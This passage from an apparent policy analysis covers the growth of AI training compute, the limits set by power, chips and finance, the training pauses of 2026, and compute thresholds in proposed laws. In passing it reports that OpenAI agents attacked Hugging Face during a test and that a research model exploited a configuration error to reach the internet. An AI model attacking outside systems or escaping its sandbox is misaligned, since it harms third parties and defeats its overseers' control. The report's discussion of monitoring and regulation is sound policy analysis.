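| Power at a single campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
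| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips available for training | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Does not apply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency is the time signals take to pass through the model and between chips. It limits how many operations a training run of fixed length can perform, because each training step has to finish before the next one starts, and processing more tokens per step helps only up to a point.

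The study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power as the tightest constraint, followed by chip production. Epoch AI based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose 16,000 H100s needed about 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers to double the work per watt, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

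The study expected US data centres to have about 30 gigawatts of power available for AI by 2030. If the best-supplied company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, the run would have 8 gigawatts. By the central estimates, this was only slightly more than the run needed. At the low end of the range, 2 gigawatts, the run would not have been possible.

Sites have since grown quickly. The largest, including Colossus 2, are already at about one gigawatt, the bottom of the range the study gave for a single campus in 2030. A summary by Epoch AI puts the site Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1.1 gigawatts. North America had about 3 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity at the end of 2023. By July 2026, AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

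Known training runs have fallen below the study's growth path. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 would have reached about 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, seven times the estimate for Grok 4. The study examined what would be technically possible and left open whether developers would pay for it, so smaller runs don't refute its conclusion. But they do mean that estimates of what is feasible are poor forecasts of the runs developers will actually carry out.

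### How fast the hardware can grow

According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, and with the assumptions used earlier for Colossus 2 (40% utilisation and 16-bit numbers), a site big enough to perform 10^28 FLOP in 100 days would exist in about September 2027. The run would finish around the start of 2028. A nine-month run could begin on a smaller site in late 2026 and finish about four months earlier. Both runs would finish after May 2027, the date that fivefold growth implies. To meet that date, a developer would have to link several sites or use 8-bit numbers.

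The essay *Slowdown After 2028* calculates a similar growth rate by comparing whole training systems. GPT-4 trained on about 24,000 A100 chips in 2022, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. The essay calculates that the speed of the largest training system increased by a factor of about 3.55 a year over that period, and that Abilene could train a model with about 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

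Training compute has grown fivefold a year while the speed of the machines has grown 3.55-fold, because training runs have also become longer. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and 3.55 × 1.4 is about five. Run length should reach its economic limit of about nine months around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Unless developers then add chips faster, growth in training compute would fall to roughly 3.5-fold a year, even with no shortage of power or money.

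Chip supply is growing more slowly than that. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has dropped further below 2.5 times a year, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Memory may be part of the reason. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, accounts for 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The rise could reflect scarcer memory or more memory on each chip, but either way the price of computing now depends more on the memory makers.

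Grid connections affect where capacity is built, because sites with power, permits and a finished connection are scarce. Anthropic's buildout with the data centre company Fluidstack, for example, spreads 1.43 gigawatts across five projects of 168 to 430 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. Using several developers also lets construction proceed in parallel, so total capacity can grow faster than capacity at any one site. This helps a training run only if the run can be split across distant data centres. The 2030 study estimated that the links between sites could support runs of at least 3 × 10^29 FLOP, so power would remain the tighter limit.

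### Longer lead times

Larger clusters take longer to build, which could slow growth even if investors remain willing to pay. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, estimates how long a developer must wait at each scale of investment:

| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
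| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build an advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

The argument assumes that few investors would commit a trillion dollars at once without knowing what the resulting models will earn. They are more likely to pay for a cluster ten times larger, see how its models sell and then decide on the next one. If each tenfold step takes a year longer than the one before, investors also wait longer for the results they need to make that decision, and the delays add up.

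OpenAI's stock of computing power was probably worth over $15 billion at the time and growing 2.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, the stock would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to around 2035. The size of this delay is uncertain. The analysis generally assumes an extra year of lead time for every tenfold increase, but it uses eight months in one passage and describes four months as plausible. xAI built the first stage of Colossus in 122 days, compared with a typical one to two years.

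If the stock of chips grows more slowly, growth in the compute used for the largest training runs may not slow immediately. Epoch AI thought training compute could still grow fivefold a year for one or two more years, until some point between September 2026 and September 2027, if developers used a larger share of their chips for training.

So far, spending has not slowed. OpenAI plans to triple its compute spending in 2026, which is faster than the 2.2-fold growth in the analysis. But orders placed in 2024 and 2025 are still turning into working data centres, so one year of data isn't enough to show whether longer lead times will matter.

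### Revenue and borrowing

The largest technology companies have long been able to pay for their data centres from the cash their businesses bring in. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building.

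Anthropic's buildout shows that lenders have so far been willing to lend. The company announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, most of it raised by outside companies that buy the equipment or construct the buildings and lease them out. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to absorb part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise, but charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest part of the debt Broadcom supports.

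Epoch AI's optimism about finance is based on this one company, in a year when its revenue rose sharply. Lenders also relied on guarantees from suppliers, who would lose income if demand for AI chips fell, so the guarantees might be hardest to get when developers most need them.

The Information describes capital, rather than chips, as the main bottleneck. It calculates a cost of nearly $7 trillion by combining an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of up to $50 billion per gigawatt with a McKinsey projection of 156 gigawatts of demand by 2030. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, the total would be about $5.9 trillion. Annual AI capex was already approaching $1 trillion in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so either total equals several years of spending at that rate.

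The two accounts also concern different borrowers. The Information spoke to executives at Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, cloud companies that finance data centres for others. A leading developer backed by Google and Broadcom may raise money much more easily. Stock markets can also affect how much a developer can raise. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed in November 2026, enough for about two one-gigawatt sites. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that its valuation reached $2 trillion on the first day and then settled at around $1.3 trillion.

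Whitfill and colleagues calculated how the slowdown after 2028 in OpenAI's spending forecast would affect the length of software tasks that AI can complete, assuming that ability grows in proportion to compute. AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and would reach an 80% success rate seven years later than without the slowdown. Harder goals are delayed more for the same reason that 10^28 FLOP is delayed more than 10^27. The researchers also assumed that AI does not speed up its own development without more compute. If it did, these delays would be shorter.

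### What could speed growth up

Revenue has grown much faster than 2025 forecasts assumed. Epoch AI justified threefold annual growth in investment partly by noting that revenue was growing at a similar rate. At that rate, revenue would grow 1.6-fold in five months, but Anthropic's annualised revenue grew more than fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026, from about $9 billion to over $47 billion. However, developers can't use this revenue for larger training runs until the necessary data centres are built.

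That forecast's aggressive scenario has a $1 trillion cluster by 2030, which would require investment to grow 3.2-fold each year, barely above the historical rate. Even continuing the historical trend would therefore require conditions almost as favorable as those in that scenario.

Developers can also give their largest run a bigger share of their chips. GPT-4.5 took about 6% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. If a company's total compute grows 2.5 times a year, its largest run can still grow fivefold a year as long as the run's share doubles each year. Starting from 6%, the share would reach about half after three years. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could also take a larger share of the world's AI compute, since together they used only 20% to 30% of it in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Reallocation can therefore keep the largest runs growing quickly for several years after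 chip supply slows, but their growth would drop suddenly once developers had no more compute to reallocate.

Larger reinforcement-learning runs would also raise compute. Much of this training consists of generating answers, which hardware and software are getting better at. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If part of the difference comes from keeping chips busier, a reinforcement-learning run of the same length will perform more operations. Some of it may come from needing fewer operations per answer, which would improve the model without adding to the compute counted under the law.

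A state-backed "AI Manhattan Project" with huge upfront spending could also shorten lead times, as could robots or AI systems that speed up construction. Epoch AI mentions both possibilities but calls the effects of automation very speculative.

### Training pauses and delays

Extrapolating a trend doesn't account for companies that have the chips and money to train but decide not to, as two of the leading developers did in the second half of 2026. The last column shows how much each delay would lower the expected compute of the largest run on a given date if the whole trend of fivefold growth shifted later by the same amount of time.

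| Developer and activity | Length of delay | Status in December 2026 | Effect at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models due for release | 2 weeks | Ended in August | 6% lower |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Unknown | Ended on 28 August | Unknown |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Ended on 1 October | 5% lower |
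| Anthropic: pre-training of its next flagship | At least 6 weeks | Continues until at least January 2027 | 17% lower |

The August pause came after OpenAI's agents attacked the website Hugging Face during a test in July. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pause did not halt all research, according to a later statement. OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This second pause lasted 11 days, according to OpenAI's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

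Some of the loss in training compute continues after a pause ends. OpenAI now uses automated systems to watch for dangerous behaviour whenever its strongest models use tools in training, and it estimates that this adds about 20% to the inference compute being monitored. If that overhead applied to an entire run, a fixed number of chips would do about 17% less training, the same reduction as a six-week delay when compute grows fivefold a year. The actual loss is smaller because the monitoring covers only part of the work.

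Anthropic has postponed pre-training from November 2026 to January 2027, and the delay is still in effect. The company wants to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident caused the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. Amodei called six weeks substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

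Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check those dates, because the company published neither the original schedule nor a way to confirm when training begins. The newsletter's view is still that the schedule changed, because on 26 October Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

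A delayed run can also end up larger. If the capacity of the largest single site keeps doubling every seven months, it grows by about 15% in six weeks. A developer that uses the extra capacity therefore loses little compute to a six-week delay.

Trend lines use release dates, so holding back a finished model makes growth look slower even if training finished on schedule. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026, according to Tech Trenches. At fivefold annual growth, compute increases by a factor of 1.7 in four months. Scripps News reports that Anthropic has again paused the general release of new advanced models, so the record for late 2026 may understate what the company has trained.

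A delay of two or six weeks is small compared with the eight-month shift caused by a threefold data error, and it doesn't affect the industry's largest run if a competitor keeps training. The trend would no longer hold if developers stopped for much longer or all stopped at the same time. The pauses of 2026 make that easier to imagine, since one incident stopped several kinds of training at OpenAI.

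### When rules change the trend

Existing laws impose duties on developers of large training runs but don't limit the size of those runs, so they affect growth only indirectly. Proposals from late 2026 would restrict training itself. Amodei wants Congress to stop developers from using a newly trained frontier model to help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, according to The National. Infocom reports that he also proposes a power to block training or deployment when a model's abilities pass certain limits without matching progress on safety. Anthropic plans to test a 14-day version of the waiting period on itself.

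A waiting period for each generation lowers the growth rate, whereas a single delay moves every later date by the same amount. If a developer trains a new flagship each year with five times the compute of the last one, a 60-day wait that added the full 60 days to every cycle would cut growth from 5 to about 4.0 times a year, and a 90-day wait would cut it to 3.6. The real effect would probably be smaller, because people could prepare the next run during the wait, but it would grow as developers came to rely on AI for more of the work.

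OpenAI has proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, which developers could raise as safeguards improve. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, with its skill at predicting text as one of the measures. Under such a rule, better training methods would bring a model to the limit with less compute, so developers would have less reason to attempt a very large run. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as an argument for common standards. A common limit could hold back every developer's largest run at the same time.

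Neither proposal is law. President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up, as Infocom notes. An expected rule could even speed up training temporarily, if developers rushed to start large runs before it took effect. The forecasts may also influence the outcome, because a projection of hundreds of models above a threshold gives lawmakers a reason to change the rules, which may in turn change how many such models developers train.

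An interval around a smooth growth curve leaves out most of this uncertainty. It measures how precisely past models determine a single constant growth rate, assuming that their deviations from the curve are independent and average out over many models. But a chip shortage, a credit crunch, a serious incident or a new law would affect many developers at once and could last for years. The largest training run in the data also dates from July 2025, so the pauses of 2026 have barely affected the fitted rate.

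Allowing for even a modest chance that the trend has broken makes the forecast interval much wider. If a forecaster sees a 75% chance that training compute has kept growing by a factor of four to six a year since Grok 4, and a 25% chance that growth has slowed to a factor of two, the 90% interval for the first 10^28 FLOP training run extends from March 2027 to October 2029. Without the possible slowdown, the interval would end in August 2027.

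## Should the thresholds move as training changes?

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year because cheaper chips let more developers train above it, including developers far behind the leaders. That is a reason to raise it. But the threshold also misses a growing number of capable models, since better training methods let a model below it match an older model above it, and this is a reason to lower it. Changing the number can't solve both problems, so several American proposals from 2026 combine compute with a test of the developer's size or replace it with a test of what the model can do.

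### Pressure in both directions

A training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million at $2 per H100-hour. If price-performance improves by 30% to 49% a year and rental prices fall in proportion, the same run will cost between $19 million and $38 million in five years, which many mid-sized companies could afford. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls this potential "scope creep", because a law written for a few rich companies would gradually apply to many more.

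The newly covered models would also be further behind the best ones. The American threshold is a fifth of Grok 4's estimated compute. If the compute used in the largest run grew fivefold a year from there, the threshold would be 1/125 of it after two years. A regulator with a small staff would then be reading reports about many unremarkable models. To keep the threshold at a fifth of the largest run, legislators would have to raise it fivefold every year.

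Algorithmic efficiency works in the opposite direction. Estimates of its yearly gain range from about threefold to about sixtyfold, mainly because researchers measure different things. The lower estimates are based on how well models predict text, and Epoch AI's 2025 forecast cited a range of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year for these. The highest are based on how little compute a newer model needs to match an older one's benchmark scores. Those scores also reflect post-training, better data and distillation from larger models, so they improve faster.

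Distillation makes the high figures harder to interpret, because someone still had to train the larger model. But European rules count only the compute used to train the small model toward their threshold, even though this understates the compute needed to develop the small model's ability.

Suppose that a certain ability takes 10^26 FLOP to produce in December 2026. The table shows how much compute it would take two years later, and how soon a developer could produce it with less than 10^25 FLOP:

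| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed in December 2028 | Cost at today's $140 million per 10^26 FLOP | Time until it takes less than 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $43 million | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | $16 million | 2.1 years |
| 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP | $5 million | 1.4 years |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | $39,000 | 7 months |

The last row is hard to believe as a forecast. Large gains have tended to come from particular changes, such as the new post-training methods of 2024, and nobody knows whether another will follow within two years. Very small models may also lack some abilities of large ones, however well developers train them.

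If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, cutting the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would keep that ability covered for only about two years. Legislators could lower the threshold every year, but after five years it would be at 4 × 10^23 FLOP. A run of that size costs under $600,000 even at today's prices, so the law would apply to small companies and university groups. A threshold that follows a fixed ability can't stay limited to a few developers, because more of them will be able to afford to train models with that ability.

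Which way the thresholds should move depends on whether an ability stays dangerous after better models exist. In cybersecurity, some of the danger may pass. Before general release, Anthropic gave its Mythos model to about 50 partners, who used it to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. A cheaper model that reaches the same level two years later will find fewer of those flaws still open, which favours concentrating on the newest and largest models. But nobody can patch the human body, so a model that could help build a biological weapon in 2026 would be about as dangerous in 2028.

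### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, news emerged that Anthropic had shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. The bill would classify models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That threshold matches the European one and is a tenth of the one in American state laws.

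The bill is based on a policy framework that Anthropic published in June. The framework covers a developer that trains very large models only if the developer also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Covered developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review these developers.

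David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the draft the day after the first reports. He wrote on X that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he added that the leading models use roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the proposed threshold of 10^25. He also argued that the rules would impose costs on smaller firms that rich laboratories could absorb more easily, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

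His factor of 100 is possible for the largest models, but no public estimate puts any model at 10^27 FLOP. The largest known run, Grok 4's, is 50 times the proposed threshold. Many of the best models are much closer to it. According to McCandlish, most Claude models of 2026 were less than a factor of ten above it, or even below it.

The size test largely answers the objection about start-ups. For example, a start-up might train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP for about $42 million, and have $40 million in AI revenue and $200 million in research spending. It would be over the compute threshold but have no duties, because it would be far below both financial thresholds. MiniMax and Z.ai probably also spent well under $1 billion a year on research, even with salaries added to their compute bills.

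Some small developers would have fewer duties than they do now. Under SB 53, a developer above 10^26 FLOP with $100 million in revenue and $400 million in research spending must publish a transparency report and report incidents. Under Anthropic's size test, it would have to do neither. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure and incident reporting, so the state duties might disappear.

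Sacks's "eventually" is harder to dismiss. The draft is private, and Baker Botts' summary doesn't mention adjusting the sums for inflation or industry growth. Inflation would matter little. At 3% a year, $500 million in ten years would be worth $372 million in today's money. Growth would matter much more. If the start-up in the example tripled its AI revenue every year, it would pass $500 million in 2.3 years. It would hardly be a small company by then, but many others might be in the same position, and the 10^25 FLOP threshold would exclude few of them because that much compute would cost only a few million dollars.

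How the bill defines AI revenue could determine which companies it covers. A large software company may add AI features to every product without selling any of them separately. If all its sales counted, it would meet the $500 million threshold, and training one model above 10^25 FLOP would bring it under the law. It might stay exempt if only separate AI products counted. Indexing the threshold to total AI revenue would keep the law limited to the biggest developers, but it would also exempt companies whose models had become more dangerous in absolute terms.

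Audits could also hurt start-ups indirectly, even with the size test. Many start-ups build on models from large developers, which could respond to the cost of audits by raising prices or releasing fewer open models. That would be a stronger reason to keep audits cheap than to choose 10^26 over 10^25, since the developers start-ups rely on most would probably be above either threshold.

### The California review

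McCandlish supported the case for a lower threshold by citing a California review, which he said had found that the 10^26 threshold excluded incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. He probably meant *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026) reports that the state's Government Operations Agency prepared that review with outside experts and dated it 16 November.

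Public accounts of the review don't confirm his description. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reproduces much of the announcement, and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists the recommendations in more detail, but neither mentions the compute threshold. The recommendations concern independent testing, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting.

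SB 53 did not cover the breach (Pho, September 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), but its compute threshold may not have been the reason. OpenAI probably became a frontier developer when it trained GPT-4.5, and it hasn't disclosed the training compute of the models that attacked Hugging Face. If training them took more than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold did not exclude them.

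The law's definition of a reportable incident is a more likely explanation. It covers only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Baker Botts notes that the recently disclosed incidents caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would therefore probably not have made the breach reportable, although it would have subjected more of the models involved in such incidents to the law's other duties.

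Newsom's executive order of September 2026 fits this explanation, since he used it to ask agencies how to expand reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The review then recommended expanded reporting and a 48-hour deadline instead of 15 days. Its recommendations aren't binding, and legislators could begin introducing bills on 7 December to carry them out.

The review also proposes requiring developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and says the state could limit the use of AI systems to design their successors. The thresholds leave out most of this computing power because it doesn't count towards any model's training total.

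### What each trigger would capture

Five hypothetical models show how the alternatives differ. A company with $20 billion in AI revenue has trained a giant model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, an efficient flagship with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and a distilled model with only 5 × 10^24 FLOP that is nearly as capable as the flagship. A new laboratory with no revenue and $1.5 billion in research spending has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A start-up with $40 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending has trained one with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. In the frontier-relative row, the threshold is a tenth of the compute used in the largest known run, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

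| Trigger | Giant | Flagship | Distilled | New laboratory | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | No | No | No | No | No |
| Above a tenth of the largest known run | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AI revenue above $500 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Above 10^25 FLOP, and either AI revenue above $500 million or research spending above $1 billion | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
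| Capability test | Probably | Probably | Probably | Probably | Depends on its score |

A threshold at 10^27 would currently exempt every model with a public compute estimate, while one at 10^25 covers start-ups' models as well as flagship models. An American threshold at 10^25 would add less work for a company that already sells its models in Europe, because it has to track the same figure for the European Commission.

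The frontier-relative threshold and Anthropic's combined test cover the same three models today, but they would soon cover different ones. If the largest run grew fivefold each year for two years, the frontier-relative threshold, set at a tenth of that run, would be 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP. If efficiency also tripled each year, a model just below that threshold could match one trained today with about 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP, or 22 times Grok 4's estimate. A frontier-relative threshold keeps the number of covered models steady, as in Kumar and Manning's forecast, but it would exempt models far more capable than any that exist now.

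It also depends on a number that developers keep secret, so a company can't work out its own duties. If a competitor had quietly finished a run of 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^26 and the flagship would be exempt. A regulator with access to developers' figures could publish a new threshold each year. That would restore predictability, but the threshold could be up to a year out of date.

Revenue is much easier to check, at least for listed companies. California legislators added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, and later raised it to $500 million (California Assembly, 2025). But revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a developer that gives its model away may earn almost nothing from it. A test based on research spending would cover laboratories without sales, although accountants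 would have to agree on what counts as AI research.

Another federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, also uses money to determine which developers face the heaviest duties. Its full licensing scheme applies only to developers with very large revenue and AI spending, according to thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*. The rest of the bill largely turns the California and New York framework into federal law.

Only a revenue test or a capability test covers the distilled model, and the revenue test does so only incidentally. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 shows how a capability test might work. It covers models based on their skill at cyber operations, which the government measures with a classified benchmark. Developers who take part in the voluntary scheme let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Small specialised models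 were not skilled enough to be covered when the order came out. Simon Mattias Koser, co-founder of the AI start-up Tzafon, told R&D World that a small model "can't really independently conduct cybersecurity work" yet.

A benchmark can reflect better algorithms without anyone changing a compute figure, but it has weaknesses that compute doesn't share. Testers can't run it until the model exists, so developers can't use it to decide whether to protect a training run from theft. Developers and outside researchers can't check their own results against a classified test. A cyber benchmark would also miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but unusually good at biology.

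Officials had no settled standard when they first made such decisions. In late June, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 publicly yet because of its cyber abilities. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, welcomed the intervention but wrote that the government had no defined standards or benchmarks for deciding when a model was safe to release. OpenAI's Sam Altman told staff that officials would approve access customer by customer for the time being. A developer planning a training run a year ahead can't predict such decisions.

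### Compute as a first filter

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate advanced AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published the following June, the experts shared his concern about judging models by size alone. Jackson (2025) reported in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* that they wanted lawmakers to also consider "evaluations of risk" and a model's "downstream footprint", meaning its effects once people use it.

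Two models trained with the same amount of compute fall on the same side of a compute threshold, even if one runs inside a single company under close supervision and the other writes code and controls computers for millions of users. The AI Act partly addresses this by including the number of users among the criteria the European Commission considers when it designates models individually. California's definition has no similar criterion.

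Defenders of compute thresholds reply that compute should only decide which models regulators examine first. Compute figures are available before training, and a threshold excludes the great majority of AI projects. Evaluations can then separate the dangerous models from the harmless ones. Defenders consider it tolerable to waste some money testing harmless models. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* similarly credits the combination of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million with giving SB 53 a clear and narrow scope for now, but calls for a better definition of a frontier model.

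Further testing can release harmless models that exceed a compute threshold, but it can't catch dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody has to examine those. As training becomes more efficient, more dangerous models fall below a fixed threshold. A threshold meant as a first filter should therefore be low, with a second test to release the harmless models and small developers it catches. A high threshold, such as 10^26 operations, is suited to identifying the few developers that should carry heavy duties without further testing.

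Anthropic's draft follows the first design. Compute and company size determine who has to test and report, but not whether a developer may release a model. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, and a federal judge would have to agree.

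California's legislators acknowledged in the opening findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). They left those risks to later legislation.

### Who can change the numbers

The European Commission can change the European threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets it do so through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, each have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect.

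In California, only the legislature can change the definition, by passing a new law. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust it by regulation, but legislators removed that power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Instead, the Department of Technology conducts a yearly review and gives the legislature recommendations. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

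The evidence for that first review may already be out of date. The California Department of Technology considered only public comments that arrived before 1 June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's draft bill and McCandlish's disclosure all came later, though the department can consider such developments on its own initiative.

Some people also oppose letting regulators change thresholds quickly. thezvi describes an early critic of the FRONTIER Act who accepted that the bill would not end open-source AI, but still condemned it because the regulator could move its thresholds. A developer planning a model two years ahead has reason to want a stable threshold. But if efficiency triples annually and a legislature takes two years to act, training an equally capable model will by then take a ninth of the compute it took when the debate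 began.

Federal law could determine California's threshold before the state's own review does. SB 53 requires the department to align its recommendations with any federal definition, to the extent that doing so serves SB 53's purposes. If Congress adopted a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the department would have to consider recommending it. If Congress also accepted Anthropic's proposal to override state law, parts of SB 53 might no longer apply.
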